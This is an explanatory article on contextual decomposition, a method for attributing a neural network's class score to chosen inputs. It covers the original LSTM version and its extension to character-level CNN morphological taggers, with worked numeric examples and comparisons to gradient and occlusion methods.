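# Contextual decomposition for explaining convolutional neural network predictions over character inputs

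## Character-based taggers and the question of what they use

Contextual decomposition is a method for explaining a single prediction of a trained neural network. It splits the network's score for a class into two parts, one attributed to chosen inputs, such as two letters of a word, and the other to everything else. W. James Murdoch, Peter Liu and Bin Yu introduced the method in January 2018 for LSTMs, networks that process a text step by step. Later that year, a group at Ghent University extended it to convolutional networks in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction* (Godin, Demuynck and colleagues, 2018). The group wanted to know which letters of a word such a network relies on when it assigns grammatical labels, and whether a linguist would point to the same letters.

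### Morphological tagging

Morphological tagging is the task of labelling words with their grammatical features, such as number, gender, case or tense. In the Spanish adjective *económicas* ("economic", feminine plural), the stem *económic* identifies the adjective, *a* marks the feminine and *s* marks the plural. A tagger should return the labels Gender=Fem and Number=Plur. For a feature that the word does not have, such as tense, it should return NA ("not applicable").

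The taggers in the 2018 study predict six features for Spanish, nine for Swedish and twelve for Finnish. In Finnish, case alone has fifteen possible values besides NA.

Letters are good evidence for tagging words, especially rare ones. *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (Kim, Jernite and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that a system that learns a separate representation for each whole word has no built-in link between *eventful* and *uneventful*. *Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging with Bidirectional Long Short-Term Memory Models and Auxiliary Loss* (Plank, Søgaard and Goldberg, 2016) measured the benefit of characters for part-of-speech tagging (noun, verb and so on) in 22 languages. With characters as its only input, the paper's network beat an established statistical tagger on 9 of the 22. Adding characters to word representations helped most on rare words, especially in Slavic and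 non-Indo-European languages.

### A mistake with a known cause

Taggers used word endings long before neural networks did. Brill's *A Report of Recent Progress in Transformation-Based Error-Driven Learning* (1994) describes a program that learns an ordered list of rules from annotated text. The program first tags an unknown word as a proper noun if it has a capital letter and as a common noun otherwise. It then tests corrections that follow a few fixed forms, such as "change tag X to tag Y if the last one to four characters are x". It adds the best-scoring correction to the list, applies it to the training text and repeats the search.

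The first rule that the program learned from *Wall Street Journal* text changes a word's tag from common noun to plural common noun if the word ends in *-s*. This rule correctly tags *tables* but mistags *mistress* as plural. A reader can trace that error to its source by going down the list of rules. The seventeenth rule corrects it by changing the tag back to singular if the word ends in *-ss*. With 148 such rules, the program correctly tagged 85.0% of unknown words.

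A neural tagger stores what it has learned across a hundred thousand or more numerical weights rather than in a list of rules, and no single weight corresponds to a rule about *-s*. If such a tagger mistook *mistress* for a plural, one could recompute every number that led to the error and still not know whether the final *s*, the double *s* or something in the stem caused it.

### From letters to a class score

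Godin and colleagues used a convolutional neural network (CNN) based on a design that Kim and colleagues had built to predict the next word of a text. The network first adds a mark to each end of the word, so *económicas* becomes `^económicas$`, a sequence of twelve characters. It then replaces each character with its embedding, a list of 50 numbers that the network adjusts during training.

The convolution itself consists of filters. A filter of width n has 50 weights for each of n neighbouring characters, plus one constant, the bias b. At every position t in the word it computes a weighted sum over the window of n characters that begins there:

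zₜ = W₀·xₜ + W₁·xₜ₊₁ + … + Wₙ₋₁·xₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + b

Here x stands for the embeddings and Wᵢ for the 50 weights at position i in the window. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. The bias is the same whatever letters the window contains.

The network then applies an activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Max-over-time pooling then keeps only the filter's highest output over all positions in the word. If a filter's sums over three windows are −0.4, 0.3 and 2.1, the ReLU turns them into 0, 0.3 and 2.1, and pooling keeps 2.1. As Kim and colleagues put it, each filter in effect picks out a character n-gram, a short run of letters as long as the filter is wide.

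Pooling discards position, so the value 2.1 does not show where in the word the filter produced it. A filter of width 1 gives the same output for an *s* at the start of a word as for one at the end. The word-boundary marks matter because they allow a filter of width 2 to respond to `s$`, which occurs only at the end.

The last layer turns the pooled values into one number per class, the class score (or logit). If c is the list of pooled values, the score of class j is

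scoreⱼ = Wⱼ·c + bⱼ

with one weight for each pooled value and a bias for the class. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities, but it does not change their order: the class with the highest score wins. Contextual decomposition works on the score and leaves the probabilities alone.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a word one character at a time, rather than in windows, and keeps a running memory. Learned gates set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new character to add and how much of the result to output. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) runs two LSTMs over the word, one from each end, and joins their final states into a single list of numbers.

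### The two taggers

The CNN of Godin and colleagues has 25, 50, 75, 100, 125 and 150 filters of widths 1 to 6 respectively, so every word, whatever its length, is represented by 525 pooled values. These filter numbers come from the smaller of Kim's two models. Unlike Godin and colleagues, Kim and colleagues used 15-dimensional embeddings and the tanh activation function, and passed the pooled values through a "highway" layer. Without that layer, Godin and colleagues' network has only a weighted sum between the pooled values and the class scores, which makes it much easier to decompose.

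The Ghent group's BiLSTM follows the character-level part of the tagger by Plank and colleagues. The group gave it 100 units in each direction to bring its number of parameters close to the CNN's. Excluding the embeddings and output layers, the CNN has about 114,000 weights and biases, and the BiLSTM has about 121,000.

Both taggers get one word at a time, without its sentence, because Godin and colleagues wanted to rule out any influence from outside the word's own characters. As a result, neither tagger can distinguish two readings of the same spelling, which a reader would do by looking at the neighbouring words.

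The training data came from Universal Dependencies 1.4, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences in many languages with a common set of labels. After duplicates were removed, the training sets held 62,556 words for Spanish, 53,547 for Finnish and only 16,295 for Swedish. The test sets held 956 unique words for Spanish, 2,246 for Finnish and 3,538 for Swedish. One network per language learns all the features at once by minimizing the sum of their errors, with a separate output layer for each feature. A small part of these languages' words also had manual segmentations, which are used later for a comparison with linguists' judgments.

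The following results are average accuracies over all features on the full test sets. The majority-vote baseline always predicts a feature's most common label.

| | Majority vote | CNN | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 82.20% | 94.81% | 95.13% |
| Spanish | 72.39% | 88.93% | 89.33% |
| Swedish | 69.79% | 90.09% | 89.45% |

Both networks clearly learned something from the letters, but the averages slightly overstate how much because some features are almost always NA. On Finnish clitics (small particles that attach to the end of a word), for example, the majority vote alone reaches 98.49%. Harder features are a better test of the taggers. On Finnish case, the majority vote gets 28.49%, the CNN 87.00% and the BiLSTM 87.89%. On Spanish gender, the figures are 54.40%, 84.62% and 84.31%.

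The two networks perform similarly. The BiLSTM is ahead by 0.32 points in Finnish and 0.40 in Spanish, and the CNN is ahead by 0.64 in Swedish. The widest gap on any single feature is 2.21 points, on Swedish gender. Godin and colleagues do not report how much these accuracies vary across repeated training runs, so differences of this size are weak evidence for ranking the architectures.

Taggers have changed since 2018. The system in *A Joint Multitask Model for Morpho-Syntactic Parsing* (Inostroza, Mistica and colleagues, 2025), which came first in a shared task covering nine languages, processes whole sentences with XLM-RoBERTa, a large pretrained multilingual network, and uses character embeddings only as a supplement. The two 2018 taggers are best seen as small test cases in which the only input is the letters of the word.

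### Attribution

The two networks have nearly equal accuracy, but they may use different letters. One tagger might label *económicas* plural because of the final *s*, another because of the pair *as*, and both would be right. Their predictions would differ only on other words. A tagger that used the final *s* alone would also label the singular *país* ("country") as plural, much as Brill's first rule did with *mistress*. Accuracy tables include such errors but do not show what caused them.

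Attribution methods are meant to find the cause of a particular output by scoring how much each input, or set of inputs, contributed to it. Several such methods existed by 2018, but Godin and colleagues thought none of them was sufficient for their question. Some of their reasons are stronger than others.

Gradients were the most common choice. The gradient of a class score with respect to an input measures how fast the score would change if that input changed very slightly. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) introduced a version for text that uses the absolute value of this derivative as the importance of each number in a word's embedding. Godin and colleagues raise the problem of saturation. Functions such as tanh flatten out for large inputs. At an input of 3, tanh has a value of 0.995 and a slope of about 0.01. The gradient therefore gives almost no credit to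 letters that raised the input to tanh to 3, even though the output would have been near zero without them.

Godin and colleagues cite the 2015 paper at this point, but that paper states more generally that first derivatives are only a rough approximation when the network is highly nonlinear. In its example, a simple recurrent network correctly classed the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the gradients put all the emphasis on the clause about the plot.

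The saturation argument is sound for the BiLSTM, which uses many tanh and sigmoid functions. It is weaker for the CNN, since a ReLU does not flatten out for positive inputs. It also does not rule out every gradient method. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), an overview of attribution for text, distinguishes sensitivity (how much the output would react to a change) from saliency (how much an input contributed to the actual output). Plain gradients measure sensitivity, while gradients multiplied by the input and integrated gradients both measure saliency. Godin and colleagues do not discuss integrated gradients, a 2017 technique that averages gradients and was a direct response to saturation.

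Another option was to plot hidden states, which shows how large an LSTM's internal values are after each word or character. But the state after the final *s* of *económicas* also contains whatever the network has retained of the nine letters before it, so a large value there can't be attributed to the *s* alone.

The remaining option was occlusion, or erasure, which blanks an input, such as a word, and records how much the score changes. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) defines importance as the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when an input is removed, averaged over examples. This value can be negative, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", where the paper's sentiment classifier did better without *bonehead*.

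Occlusion is easy to understand and makes few assumptions about the network, but it can mislead when inputs interact. If either of two letters is enough to keep a score high, blanking one of them changes nothing, so each appears useless. With max-over-time pooling, removing a letter may also let a different window supply the filter's highest output, in which case the change in score reflects both the loss of the old window and the arrival of the new one. Godin and colleagues object that hidden-state plots and word removal both give limited, local interpretations and do not model the fine-grained interactions of groups of inputs.

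Occlusion can blank two letters together, and Li and colleagues went further by training a program to find the smallest set of words whose removal flips a decision. But for a word such as *kronor*, the Swedish plural of *krona*, we naturally want to know how much of the score for "plural" comes jointly from the two letters of the ending *or*. Contextual decomposition measures this while leaving the word intact, and it can assign one number to any set of characters, adjacent or not.

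## The original decomposition, for LSTMs

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition (CD) for LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. These networks take words rather than characters as input, and CD scored phrases of neighbouring words. Earlier methods scored single words, and Murdoch and colleagues found that these scores often reflected the prediction for the whole review. Strongly negative phrases in a positive review were scored as neutral or even positive.

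### Splitting the hidden state

While it reads, an LSTM keeps two lists of numbers, the memory c (or cell state) and the hidden state h. Both start at zero. At each word t, the network takes the word's embedding xₜ and the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁ and computes:

- fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + V_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f), the forget gate (old memory to keep)
- iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + V_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i), the input gate (new content to add)
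- gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + V_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g), the new content
- oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + V_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o), the output gate
- cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ, the new memory
- hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ), the new hidden state

The W and V terms are learned weights, and the b terms are biases. The sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two lists. After the last word, T, the class scores are W·h_T, each a weighted sum of the entries of the final hidden state.

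The aim of CD is to write the hidden state at every step as

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ

where the relevant part β comes from the chosen phrase alone and the remaining part γ holds every contribution that involves something else. The class scores then split as well, into W·β_T and W·γ_T. The number W·β_T is the phrase's score for a class. It can be read like a coefficient in logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns one weight per word and adds up the weights of the words it finds.

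Weighted sums are easy to split, because V(β + γ) equals Vβ + Vγ, but activation functions are harder. If the phrase contributes 2 to the input of a tanh and the other words contribute 1, the output is tanh(3) = 0.995, but tanh(2) + tanh(1) = 1.726. Gates are also hard to split, because they multiply one mixture of phrase and context by another.

### Sharing out an activation function

For the activation functions, CD must write tanh(y₁ + … + y_N) as a sum L(y₁) + … + L(y_N), with one share for each summand. Murdoch and colleagues call this step linearization, although the shares are not linear functions of the summands.

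One way to get such shares is a telescoping sum. It adds the summands one at a time and credits each with the change that it causes in the output. The shares always add up to the right total, but they depend on the order:

| Order | Share of the 2 | Share of the 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 first | 0.964 | 0.031 | 0.995 |
| 1 first | 0.233 | 0.762 | 0.995 |
| Average | 0.599 | 0.396 | 0.995 |

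Whichever summand comes first gets most of the credit, because tanh has little room left to rise once its input is large.

An earlier method had used a telescoping sum on purpose. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, credited each word with what it had added to the memory, scaled down by all later forget gates, and then shared out the final tanh in the order of the words. This "cell decomposition" has a natural order to follow. Inside a gate there is none, because the contributions of the current word, the earlier part of the phrase, the other words and the bias all arrive together. CD therefore averages over all possible orders:

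L(yₖ) = (1/N!) · Σ [tanh(P + yₖ) − tanh(P)]

The sum runs over all N! orders, and P is the total of the summands that come before yₖ in a given order. For two summands this becomes

L(y₁) = ½ [tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

which gives the 0.599 in the table, where a plain gradient would suffer from saturation.

There are at most four summands, and so at most 24 orders to evaluate. The same formula works for the sigmoid with one adjustment. Because σ(0) is 0.5 rather than 0, the differences add up to 0.5 less than the gate's value. The shares add up to exactly the gate's value if the bias always comes first and is assigned all of σ(b).

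Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they used only the orders that begin with the bias, though they give no figures. Godin and colleagues later used the same arrangement, with bias, phrase and remainder as the three summands of a ReLU. The choice matters a good deal. If the 1 in the example is the bias and the 2 comes from the phrase, the phrase gets 0.599 under the full average but only 0.233 with the bias first.

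Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, object to putting the bias first. The bias then gets the same share however large the other summands are, and they argue that this share is too large. They computed both versions for an LSTM that predicts the next word, and checked whether it preferred the right verb form in simple sentences with a singular subject. When they kept only the subject's contribution and dropped every product with a gate's bias, the LSTM chose correctly in 69.7% of cases under the full average and in 7.7% with the bias first. Their general conclusions were the same with both versions, although the individual numbers clearly differed.

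### The link to Shapley values

The average over orders comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its players. The players join one by one in a random order, and each is paid the average amount by which their arrival raises the team's earnings. For a single tanh, the players are the terms summed inside it, and a team's earnings are the tanh of its members' sum.

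This division has a strong claim to be the fair one. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, give three conditions that only Shapley values meet together:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that always make the same difference get the same share.
- **Monotonicity:** if an input makes at least as large a difference in one model as in another, whatever other inputs are present, its share in the first model is at least as large.

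*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) derives the same formula from different conditions, one of which is that a player's share in the sum of two games must equal the sum of its shares in each game.

With all orders included, CD's shares at a single tanh are exact Shapley values. Putting the bias first breaks the symmetry condition, because a bias and a word's contribution of equal size no longer get equal shares. Even with all orders included, a phrase's final score only approximates its Shapley value in the whole network. Calculating that value exactly would require running the network on every subset of the words, or about a million runs for a 20-word review. CD instead divides the credit at each activation function separately and passes the results on. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (Kersten, Wong and colleagues,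 2021) therefore describes CD as a polynomial approach to approximating Shapley values.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which makes the same compromise. DeepLIFT compares a network's activations with those for a neutral reference input. One of its rules groups contributions by sign and averages over the two orders in which the groups can be added, just as CD does for two summands. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes this rule as computing exact Shapley values for each group and then dividing them proportionally among the group's members. CD instead groups the summands by where they came from, so it can follow one phrase through the network.

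### Multiplying the gates

Once the gates are sums of shares, their products can be multiplied out like brackets in school algebra. Take the product iₜ ⊙ gₜ, which adds new content to the memory. Each factor has a share from the phrase, a share from the other words and a share from the bias, so there are nine cross-terms. CD assigns them as follows:

| | gₜ: phrase | gₜ: other words | gₜ: bias |
|---|---|---|---|
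| **iₜ: phrase** | β | γ | β |
| **iₜ: other words** | γ | γ | γ |
| **iₜ: bias** | β | γ | γ |

A cross-term goes to β if its factors come only from the phrase, or from the phrase and a bias. The product of two biases goes to γ because neither factor comes from the phrase. The current word's contribution counts as part of the phrase's if the word lies inside the phrase, and as part of the other words' if not.

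For example, suppose one entry of iₜ has shares 0.3 (phrase), 0.1 (other words) and 0.5 (bias), and the same entry of gₜ has shares 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1. The product of the two entries is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. β receives 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.51, and γ receives the remaining −0.06.

The product fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ is split the same way. The old memory cₜ₋₁ is already the sum of a β part and a γ part. The products of its β part with the phrase's share and the bias's share of the forget gate go to β, and all other products go to γ. Jumelet and colleagues count 15 cross-terms from the two products, of which 5 go to β.

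Adding up the two β results and the two γ results gives the new memory, cₜ = βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ. The last step is the hidden state:

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ L(βᶜₜ) + oₜ ⊙ L(γᶜₜ) = βₜ + γₜ

Here CD splits the tanh between two summands but leaves the output gate whole. Murdoch and colleagues tried splitting the gate in the same way as the forget gate, but this did not improve the results. Jumelet and colleagues do split it. Leaving it whole is a drawback in principle, because oₜ depends on all the words read so far and also scales the phrase's part. But it multiplies both parts of an entry by the same positive number, so their signs and ratio stay the same.

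The calculation needs no retraining, and the network's prediction stays the same. It does need a separate pass through the text for every phrase.

### How far β belongs to the phrase alone

The two parts add up almost exactly to the network's output. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, measured an average relative error below 0.00001 in the class scores. They point out, however, that the split between the parts can still be wrong. Changing the words outside the phrase can change β, which should hold only the phrase's contribution.

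Under the two-summand formula, a phrase that contributes 2 to the input of a tanh gets a share of 0.599 if the other words contribute 1, and 1.244 if they contribute −1. The second share is about twice the first and larger than any value tanh can take. CD keeps the cross-terms with other words out of β, but those words still affect the size of the shares that go into β.

CD's treatment of cross-terms is also open to question, because a phrase can keep nearly all its credit after the network has forgotten most of it. Suppose that a phrase has put 0.5 into the memory, and that the forget gate at a later word has a value of 0.1, made up of 0.9 from the bias and −0.8 from that word. The memory then retains only 0.05 of the phrase's 0.5. CD records this as 0.45 in β and −0.40 in γ, which counts the forgetting as a contribution of the context.

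The strict rule is suitable for measuring what a phrase contributes by itself, but not for measuring how much of the phrase is left at the end. Jumelet and colleagues think the rule discards relevant information. In their example, the form of a verb depends only on its subject, but the words in between determine when the network should use what it has stored about the subject. They therefore let β include products in which the context opens or closes a gate on content from the phrase.

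### Interaction scores

Because CD can score any phrase, it can also measure what two parts contribute jointly beyond their separate contributions:

interaction(A, B) = score(A and B together) − score(A) − score(B)

CD assigns the products of A with B to γ when it scores A alone, but to β when it scores A and B together. Subtracting the separate scores of A and B from their joint score therefore recovers these products, along with any change in how the activation functions divide credit. If "not bad" scored 1, "not" −0.5 and "bad" −2 (invented numbers), the interaction would be 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5. The two word scores sum to −2.5, so adding them can't give the interaction.

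Saphra and Lopez apply the same subtraction to the hidden states and divide the size of the result by the size of the joint part. They illustrate the idea with "slice of cake", whose meaning follows from its words, and "piece of cake", whose idiomatic meaning ("an easy task") does not. One would therefore expect a larger interaction in the idiom.

### Tests on reviews

Murdoch and colleagues trained LSTMs on two collections of reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains movie reviews of 2 to 52 words, with human labels for each review and for the phrases within it. The LSTM classified 87.2% of these reviews correctly. The other collection contains Yelp reviews of businesses, on which the LSTM had an error rate of 4.6%. To limit computing time, the group tested explanations on only those Yelp reviews that had up to 40 words.

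They started with single words, comparing each word's score with its coefficient in a logistic regression trained on the same task. The figures are correlations:

| Method | Stanford | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |
| Leave one out (occlusion) | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 |

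CD comes first on one collection and second on the other. Its lead over integrated gradients on the Stanford reviews is small.

I also doubt that a high correlation is a good sign. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, object that the regression treats a review as a bag of words, ignoring the order and context that an LSTM can use. If an LSTM processes "favorite" differently in different sentences, an accurate explanation should give it different scores, and that would lower the correlation. The comparison also favors CD in particular, because CD moves most of the effects of context into γ. I would use the table to check that the scores are not nonsense, rather than to rank the methods.

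The phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative, but the word "favorite" is strongly positive, with a regression coefficient in the 93rd percentile. The four other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or highly negative, while CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues then searched the Yelp reviews for similar cases, in which a phrase of up to five words contains a shorter one of the opposite sentiment. The scores of the positive and negative shorter phrases had clearly separate distributions under CD and nearly identical ones under the other methods.

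The group also tested longer passages. In one movie review, the writer praises an actress but complains about her choice of roles, and the LSTM classified the review as negative. Only CD scored the praise as positive. The group then collected Stanford reviews in which a phrase covering one third to two thirds of the text has the opposite label to the whole review. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to measure how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones. CD reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, leave one out 0.58, integrated gradients 0.33 and cell decomposition 0. A value of 0.74 means that, at the best cut-off, the share of negative phrases scoring below it is 74 percentage points higher than the share of positive phrases.

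Gradient times input had the lowest correlation for single words in the Stanford reviews but came second here, so the two tests evidently measure different things. The objection about context also applies here because, as Arras and colleagues note, human labels for phrases leave out the rest of the sentence too. The test therefore supports the claim that CD recovers what a phrase means on its own, but it is weaker evidence about how the phrase affected the LSTM's prediction for a particular review.

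Murdoch and colleagues used interaction scores to study negation. They searched the Stanford training set for short phrases with one of eleven negation words near the start, such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". They then subtracted the scores of the negation word and of the words it negates from the score of the whole phrase. With CD, the interactions that turned a phrase positive were clearly separate from those that turned it negative, and both lay at the outer edges of the range for all short phrases. Leave one out, the only other method compared that can produce such scores, gave two distributions that overlapped around zero. This is the paper's best evidence that CD captures something word scores miss, although the group presents it as a plot without a summary statistic.

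Arras and colleagues ran a test that needs no bag-of-words model or phrase labels. They deleted up to three words from each sentence, starting with those a method scored highest for the correct class, and measured how far the accuracy of a sentiment LSTM fell. On a scale where random deletion scores 0 and deletion guided by occlusion scores 100, CD scored 92 and gradient times input 66. The scale favours occlusion, which itself works by removing words, so 92 is a good result. CD scored only 36 when they took sentences the LSTM had misclassified, deleted the words with the lowest scores for the correct class, and measured how far accuracy rose. They also found a more serious weakness in a small arithmetic task, where CD recovered the two inputs of an addition but not those of a subtraction.

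## The decomposition of a convolutional network, layer by layer

Decomposing a CNN takes fewer steps than decomposing an LSTM because a CNN has no gates, so there are no products of phrase and context to assign to either the relevant part β or the remaining part γ. Godin and colleagues carry both parts through the network's four operations: the weighted sum in each filter, the ReLU, max-over-time pooling and the weighted sum that produces the class score. Here β is the contribution of a chosen set of characters, S, rather than a phrase.

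The decomposition of a small network can be calculated by hand. Suppose the word consists of the characters *k*, *o* and *r*, without boundary marks, and the network has a single filter of width 2 with a bias of −0.5. The filter has two windows, (k, o) and (o, r). The numbers for the characters are invented and represent the products of the filter's weights with the characters' embeddings.

| Window | First character | Second character | Bias | Sum | After ReLU |
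|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (k, o) | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| (o, r) | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The *o* adds −1 in one window and 2 in the other because the filter has separate weights for its first and second positions. Pooling keeps the 2.5 from the window (o, r).

### Splitting the filter's sum

The set S lists positions in the word rather than letters. In *kronor*, the *o* of the stem and the *o* of the ending are separate candidates, and S can contain either, both or neither. For the window that begins at position t, the algorithm adds up the terms of the chosen characters and the terms of the others separately:

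βₜ = sum of Wᵢ·xₜ₊ᵢ over every i for which position t+i is in S

γₜ = sum of Wᵢ·xₜ₊ᵢ over every i for which position t+i is not in S

zₜ = βₜ + γₜ + b

This step is exact because the filter's sum already has one term per character, and the algorithm only sorts those terms into two groups. If S contains only the *r*, the window (o, r) has β = 1 and γ = 2. The window (k, o) doesn't contain the *r*, so it has β = 0 and γ = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

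The bias belongs to no character. Godin and colleagues treat it as neutral and keep it as a third summand for the moment.

Boundary marks count as characters, so S may include them, and CD can score `a$`, an *a* at the end of a word, as a single pattern. But when the group compared CD with linguists' segmentations, it left the marks out of the candidate sets because the linguists had not annotated them. In that comparison, any term that a filter computes from the end mark goes to γ, even if the filter responds to a final *a* because the mark follows it.

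### Sharing out the ReLU

The input of the ReLU is the sum of three terms, β, γ and b. As in the LSTM version, the algorithm divides the output among them by averaging over the orders in which they can be added. Godin and colleagues' formula uses all six possible orders. It does not include the restriction to orders that begin with the bias, which Murdoch and colleagues found to work better in LSTMs.

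With R for the ReLU, the average for β comes to

L(β) = ⅙ · [2R(β) + R(β+γ) − R(γ) + R(β+b) − R(b) + 2(R(β+γ+b) − R(γ+b))]

Each weight is the number of orders, out of the six in which β, γ and the bias can be added, that put β in a given position. β comes first in two orders, second after γ in one, second after the bias in one, and last in two.

For S = {r}, the winning window gives the following shares, with one row for each order.

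| Order | Share of *r* | Share of *o* | Share of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, o, bias | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| r, bias, o | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| o, r, bias | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| o, bias, r | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| bias, r, o | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| bias, o, r | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.917** | **1.917** | **−0.333** |

The averages add up to 2.5, the filter's output. In the first four rows the running total never drops below zero, so the ReLU changes nothing and each share equals its summand. In the last two rows the bias comes first, and the ReLU turns −0.5 into 0. The bias's share is therefore 0, and the next letter's share is reduced by 0.5. On average, this lowers the shares of *r* and *o* by 0.083 each. If a window had no negative summand, every share would equal its summand.

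The algorithm then adds the bias's share to γ:

βᶜₜ = L(βₜ)

γᶜₜ = L(γₜ) + L(b)

The superscript c marks the values after the ReLU. In the example, β is 0.917 and γ is 1.917 − 0.333 = 1.583. Godin and colleagues put the bias in γ because β should hold only what comes directly from S. They note that the total is exact but its division between β and γ is approximate.

As a result, γ isn't a score for the other characters. Finding what the *o* contributes requires running the decomposition again with S = {o}, which gives 1.917, not the 1.583 in γ. The scores of a set and of the characters outside it therefore don't add up to the filter's output. Here they sum to 0.917 + 1.917 = 2.833, which is 0.333 more than the output.

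### Pooling: one position for both parts

After the ReLU, the filter has one β and one γ for each window, and pooling has to reduce these to one of each. Godin and colleagues first find the position p at which the whole output, β and γ together, is highest. They then pass on the β and the γ of that position:

p = the position t with the highest βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ

β = βᶜₚ and γ = γᶜₚ

It might seem more natural to apply the maximum to β and γ separately, as the network applies it to the whole output. The letter *k* shows why this would go wrong. For S = {k}, the two windows have these values:

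| Window | Whole output | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (k, o) | 0 | 0.167 | −0.167 |
| (o, r) | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

In the window (k, o), the *k* gets a positive share even though the output is zero. In the two orders that begin with *k*, it raises the ReLU's output to 0.5 before the *o* and the bias bring it back down. In the other four orders, adding *k* doesn't change the output, so its average contribution is 1/6.

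Taking the maxima of β and γ separately would combine the 0.167 from one window with the 2.5 from the other, for a total of 2.667, although the filter's output is 2.5. The highest β plus the highest γ is always at least as large as the highest sum of the two, and it is larger unless both maxima occur at the same position. With 525 filters, these errors could accumulate, and the parts would no longer add up to the class score.

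Taking separate maxima would also credit the *k* with a value from a window that pooling had discarded. Under the rule Godin and colleagues use, the *k* gets 0 because it lies outside the window that pooling selected, so nothing it contributed reaches the next layer.

The winning position does not depend on S, because the whole output is the same however it is divided. A filter therefore has the same winning window for every set of characters in a word. This keeps the scores of different sets comparable, and it also means the algorithm needs less computation than it appears to.

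### Differences from occlusion

Occlusion, done here by setting a letter's embedding to zeros, gives similar results for this small network. Occluding the *r* lowers the filter's pooled output by 1, occluding the *o* lowers it by 2, and occluding the *k* leaves it unchanged. The corresponding CD shares are 0.917, 1.917 and 0.

Occlusion and CD no longer agree when blanking a character makes a different window the maximum. Suppose the term for *k* is 3 instead of 0.5. The window (k, o) then has an output of 1.5, and (o, r) is still the maximum at 2.5. Blanking the *o* removes its −1 from the first window as well as its 2 from the second. The first window rises to 2.5 and now has the larger output, so the pooled output does not change. Occlusion therefore gives the *o* a score of 0, while CD still gives it 1.917.

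Both numbers are correct, but CD shows where the 2.5 came from in the word as it stands, while occlusion shows what the filter would have produced without the *o*. The CD number is more useful for finding out which letters a tagger used, but it would be misleading as a forecast of how the tagger would label the word with a different letter in that position.

CD also misses one effect that letters have on each other. If the term for *k* were 5, the window (k, o) would have the largest value, 3.5, and the contribution of *r* would fall from 0.917 to 0 even though the *r* had not changed. The choice of window determines which letters can receive a contribution, but CD takes that choice as given and does not attribute it to any letter.

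### From pooled values to the class score

The last layer is a weighted sum, so it splits without any approximation. Let β and γ now stand for the lists of pooled parts, with one entry per filter. The score of class j is

scoreⱼ = Wⱼ·β + Wⱼ·γ + bⱼ

where Wⱼ holds the class's weights for the pooled values (not the filter weights Wᵢ of the first step). The contribution score of S is the first term, Wⱼ·β. The output bias bⱼ stays apart, unlike the filter's bias, whose share went to γ.

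If the example's filter has a weight of 2 for the class "plural", the *r* contributes 2 × 0.917 = 1.83 to that class's score, and the remaining part contributes 2 × 1.583 = 3.17. These add up to 5, twice the filter's output, and adding the output bias gives the full score.

A full tagger adds up 525 such products, some of which may be negative. A product is negative if the letter raises the output of a filter with a negative class weight or lowers the output of a filter with a positive one. If a second filter gave the *r* a share of 1 and had a class weight of −1.5, the contribution of *r* would fall from 1.83 to 0.33. A small total may therefore hide large effects that nearly cancel out, but the same calculation also provides the products for the individual filters.

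CD does not split the softmax, and the effect of 1.83 points on a class's probability depends on the other classes' scores. With two classes, a score of 5 against 3 gives a probability of 0.88, while 5 against 4.9 gives 0.52.

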